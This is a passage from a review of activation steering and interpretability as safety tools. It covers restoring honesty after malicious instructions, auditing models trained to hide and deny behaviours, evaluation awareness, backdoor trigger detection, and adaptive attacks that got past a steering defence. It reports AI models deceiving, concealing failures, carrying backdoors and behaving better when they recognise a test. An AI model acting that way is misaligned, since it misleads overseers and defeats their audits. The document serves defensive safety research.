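Steering recovered most of the lost compassion but only 55% to 77% of the lost honesty. On the judge's scale, a score between 60 and 75 means partial disclosure, and an average in that range can include answers that are still deceptive. The researchers chose the best layer and strength from the same sweep that produced these scores, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

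Much of the gain in honesty came from changing how the model processed the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens the model wrote, honesty reached just 38 to 42. Compassion reached 62 with all three methods. Steering only the answer is therefore a much weaker defence against a malicious instruction the model has already read.

The gated methods can still make large changes to the tokens they steer. The best target setting for honesty was 36 standard deviations above the average for honest answers. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the researchers averaged each answer's activations before calculating the standard deviation, and such averages vary less than the activations of individual tokens. Even so, the gate mainly limits how many tokens the method changes, so the size of each change needs its own limit.

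### Long conversations and ordinary tasks

Herbster and colleagues also tested steering over several turns, with another copy of the model playing the user. The honesty test used 20 five-turn scenarios, and in each turn the user asked about a different part of a concealed failure. The compassion test used 40 ten-turn conversations. All three methods restored the target trait, and in the honesty test they came close to the unsteered model with a good system message.

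In the compassion test, text quality declined over the ten turns with the constant push but remained stable with the gated methods. The constant push also produced the most repetition in both tests, measured by reused sentences and four-word sequences. The mirror method produced the least, and the target method fell in between. Repetition rises in any long conversation, so the researchers compared each method with unsteered conversations of the same length.

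At the settings chosen for these tests, the constant push also lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of written answers, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The mirror method preserved ability best, and the target method did nearly as well except when steering Llama towards honesty. A detector that separates honest answers from dishonest ones can still wrongly flag a lot of text that is neither. In Llama, ordinary text often fell near or below the honesty threshold, so the target method changed activations that had nothing to do with lying.

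The same honesty vector also worked outside the original tests. On MASK, a benchmark of whether models lie under pressure, it raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror method. In Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors deceive the other players, steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method.

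The vector also worked on a version of Llama fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method. Both scores are well above the original 56.3%, so steering added honesty instead of restoring the model's earlier state. The vector came from the original model, which suggests that developers could build one from a version they trust and use it on later versions.

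These results make gated steering a promising safeguard against a known kind of dishonesty. They are weaker evidence that it would work against attackers, because the malicious messages asked for bad behaviour without trying to defeat the steering. Herbster and colleagues leave refusals to future work, so the experiments also don't show whether the honesty vector weakens refusals as some harmless vectors do.

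### Auditing a model before release

Steering is more useful when a person can check its results. In AuditBench, an AI agent investigates a model trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. Herbster and colleagues report that the agent found the behaviour about 80% to 90% of the time when using the gated honesty methods. With the original benchmark's honesty-steering tool, the rate on the same models was about 40%. A false confession does limited harm here because the agent can test whether the model really behaves that way.

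Auditors can also use steering to test an explanation of a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to a single refusal feature that kept attention away from the correct answer. Steering against that feature raised accuracy to 93%, which is good evidence that the feature caused most of the drop.

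A harder problem for auditors is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave better than in ordinary use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. When they used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's activations indicated evaluation awareness that its output didn't mention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

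In principle, an auditor can reduce this awareness by finding a direction that represents "this is a test", subtracting it and rerunning the test. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But steering can also cause misbehaviour directly, since even random vectors can weaken refusals. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests without steering, 9% with the awareness direction removed and 8% with random vectors of the same length. The general disturbance from steering would then account for six of the seven added percentage points, and reduced awareness could account for only one. If the model doesn't behave worse, the auditor still has to show that steering reduced its awareness.

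Steering vectors can be found without labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, took them from individual neurons in the feedforward networks of open models. When active, each of these neurons adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The researchers chose neurons by the text that activated them and by their contribution to the output. Steering with those neurons' vectors worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

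In channel terms, a neuron's vector has an advantage over a difference of means because the later layers learned to process it during training. But the neuron normally adds its vector only in certain contexts and at limited size. Steering that adds the vector to every token also applies it outside those contexts, so the layers' training doesn't guarantee that strong steering is safe.

Auditing tools are still poor at finding unknown triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a backdoor's trigger from its harmful action, where the trigger had a recognisable meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They trained steering vectors to produce the action without the trigger, then compared these vectors with sparse autoencoder features. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A wider benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026), found that some methods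 can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor. An audit that finds no backdoor is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Anthropic is similarly cautious about tools that work on activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch by reading their text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into language, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Steering carries an added risk of side effects because it changes activations, whereas these monitors only read them.

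### Tests that a safety claim should pass

Researchers should test steering in small steps across the full range of strengths, not just at the chosen setting, because the same vector can have different effects at other strengths. Hewitt therefore recommends relying on strong evaluations instead of assuming that a direction has one meaning. Researchers should also report relative strength so that others can compare the results, and count harmful answers, refusals and gibberish separately. They should check that the model still carries out ordinary tasks, as Russinovich did, because an agent that has stopped doing anything will also appear to resist attacks.

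Every test of a steering vector needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length, applied to the same layers and tokens. If the random vectors work as well, the steering vector's direction isn't responsible for the effect. One random vector isn't enough, because some are much more harmful than others.

The prompts should include unfamiliar topics and formats, and attacks by people who know about the steering and can adapt to it. Replaying old attacks is a weaker test. None of 2,052 replayed attacks by human testers got past CounterSteer, but an attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded in almost a fifth of cases. The number of attempts also matters. If 18 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. After 2,052 failures, the limit is about 0.15%, but only for attacks like those in the test.

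The tests should include free-form answers, and researchers should read a sample of them, because multiple-choice scores and AI judges both miss some of the damage.

Steering is more likely to fail at least once in a long conversation than in a single answer. If it fails on 2% of answers and the failures are independent, a conversation with 50 answers has a 64% chance of containing at least one failure. Real failures may cluster, because a bad answer becomes part of the prompt for the next one. Testers should therefore report how many whole conversations stayed safe, as well as the average score per answer.

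Finally, researchers should check whether the model detects the steering or recovers from it. A model that detects steering during an audit could infer that it is being tested. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), a review of a year of experiments with injected concepts, concludes that the evidence on whether models can detect steering is still "fairly messy". Developers should repeat this check after any further training, since training models to detect steering has also changed how strongly they respond to it.
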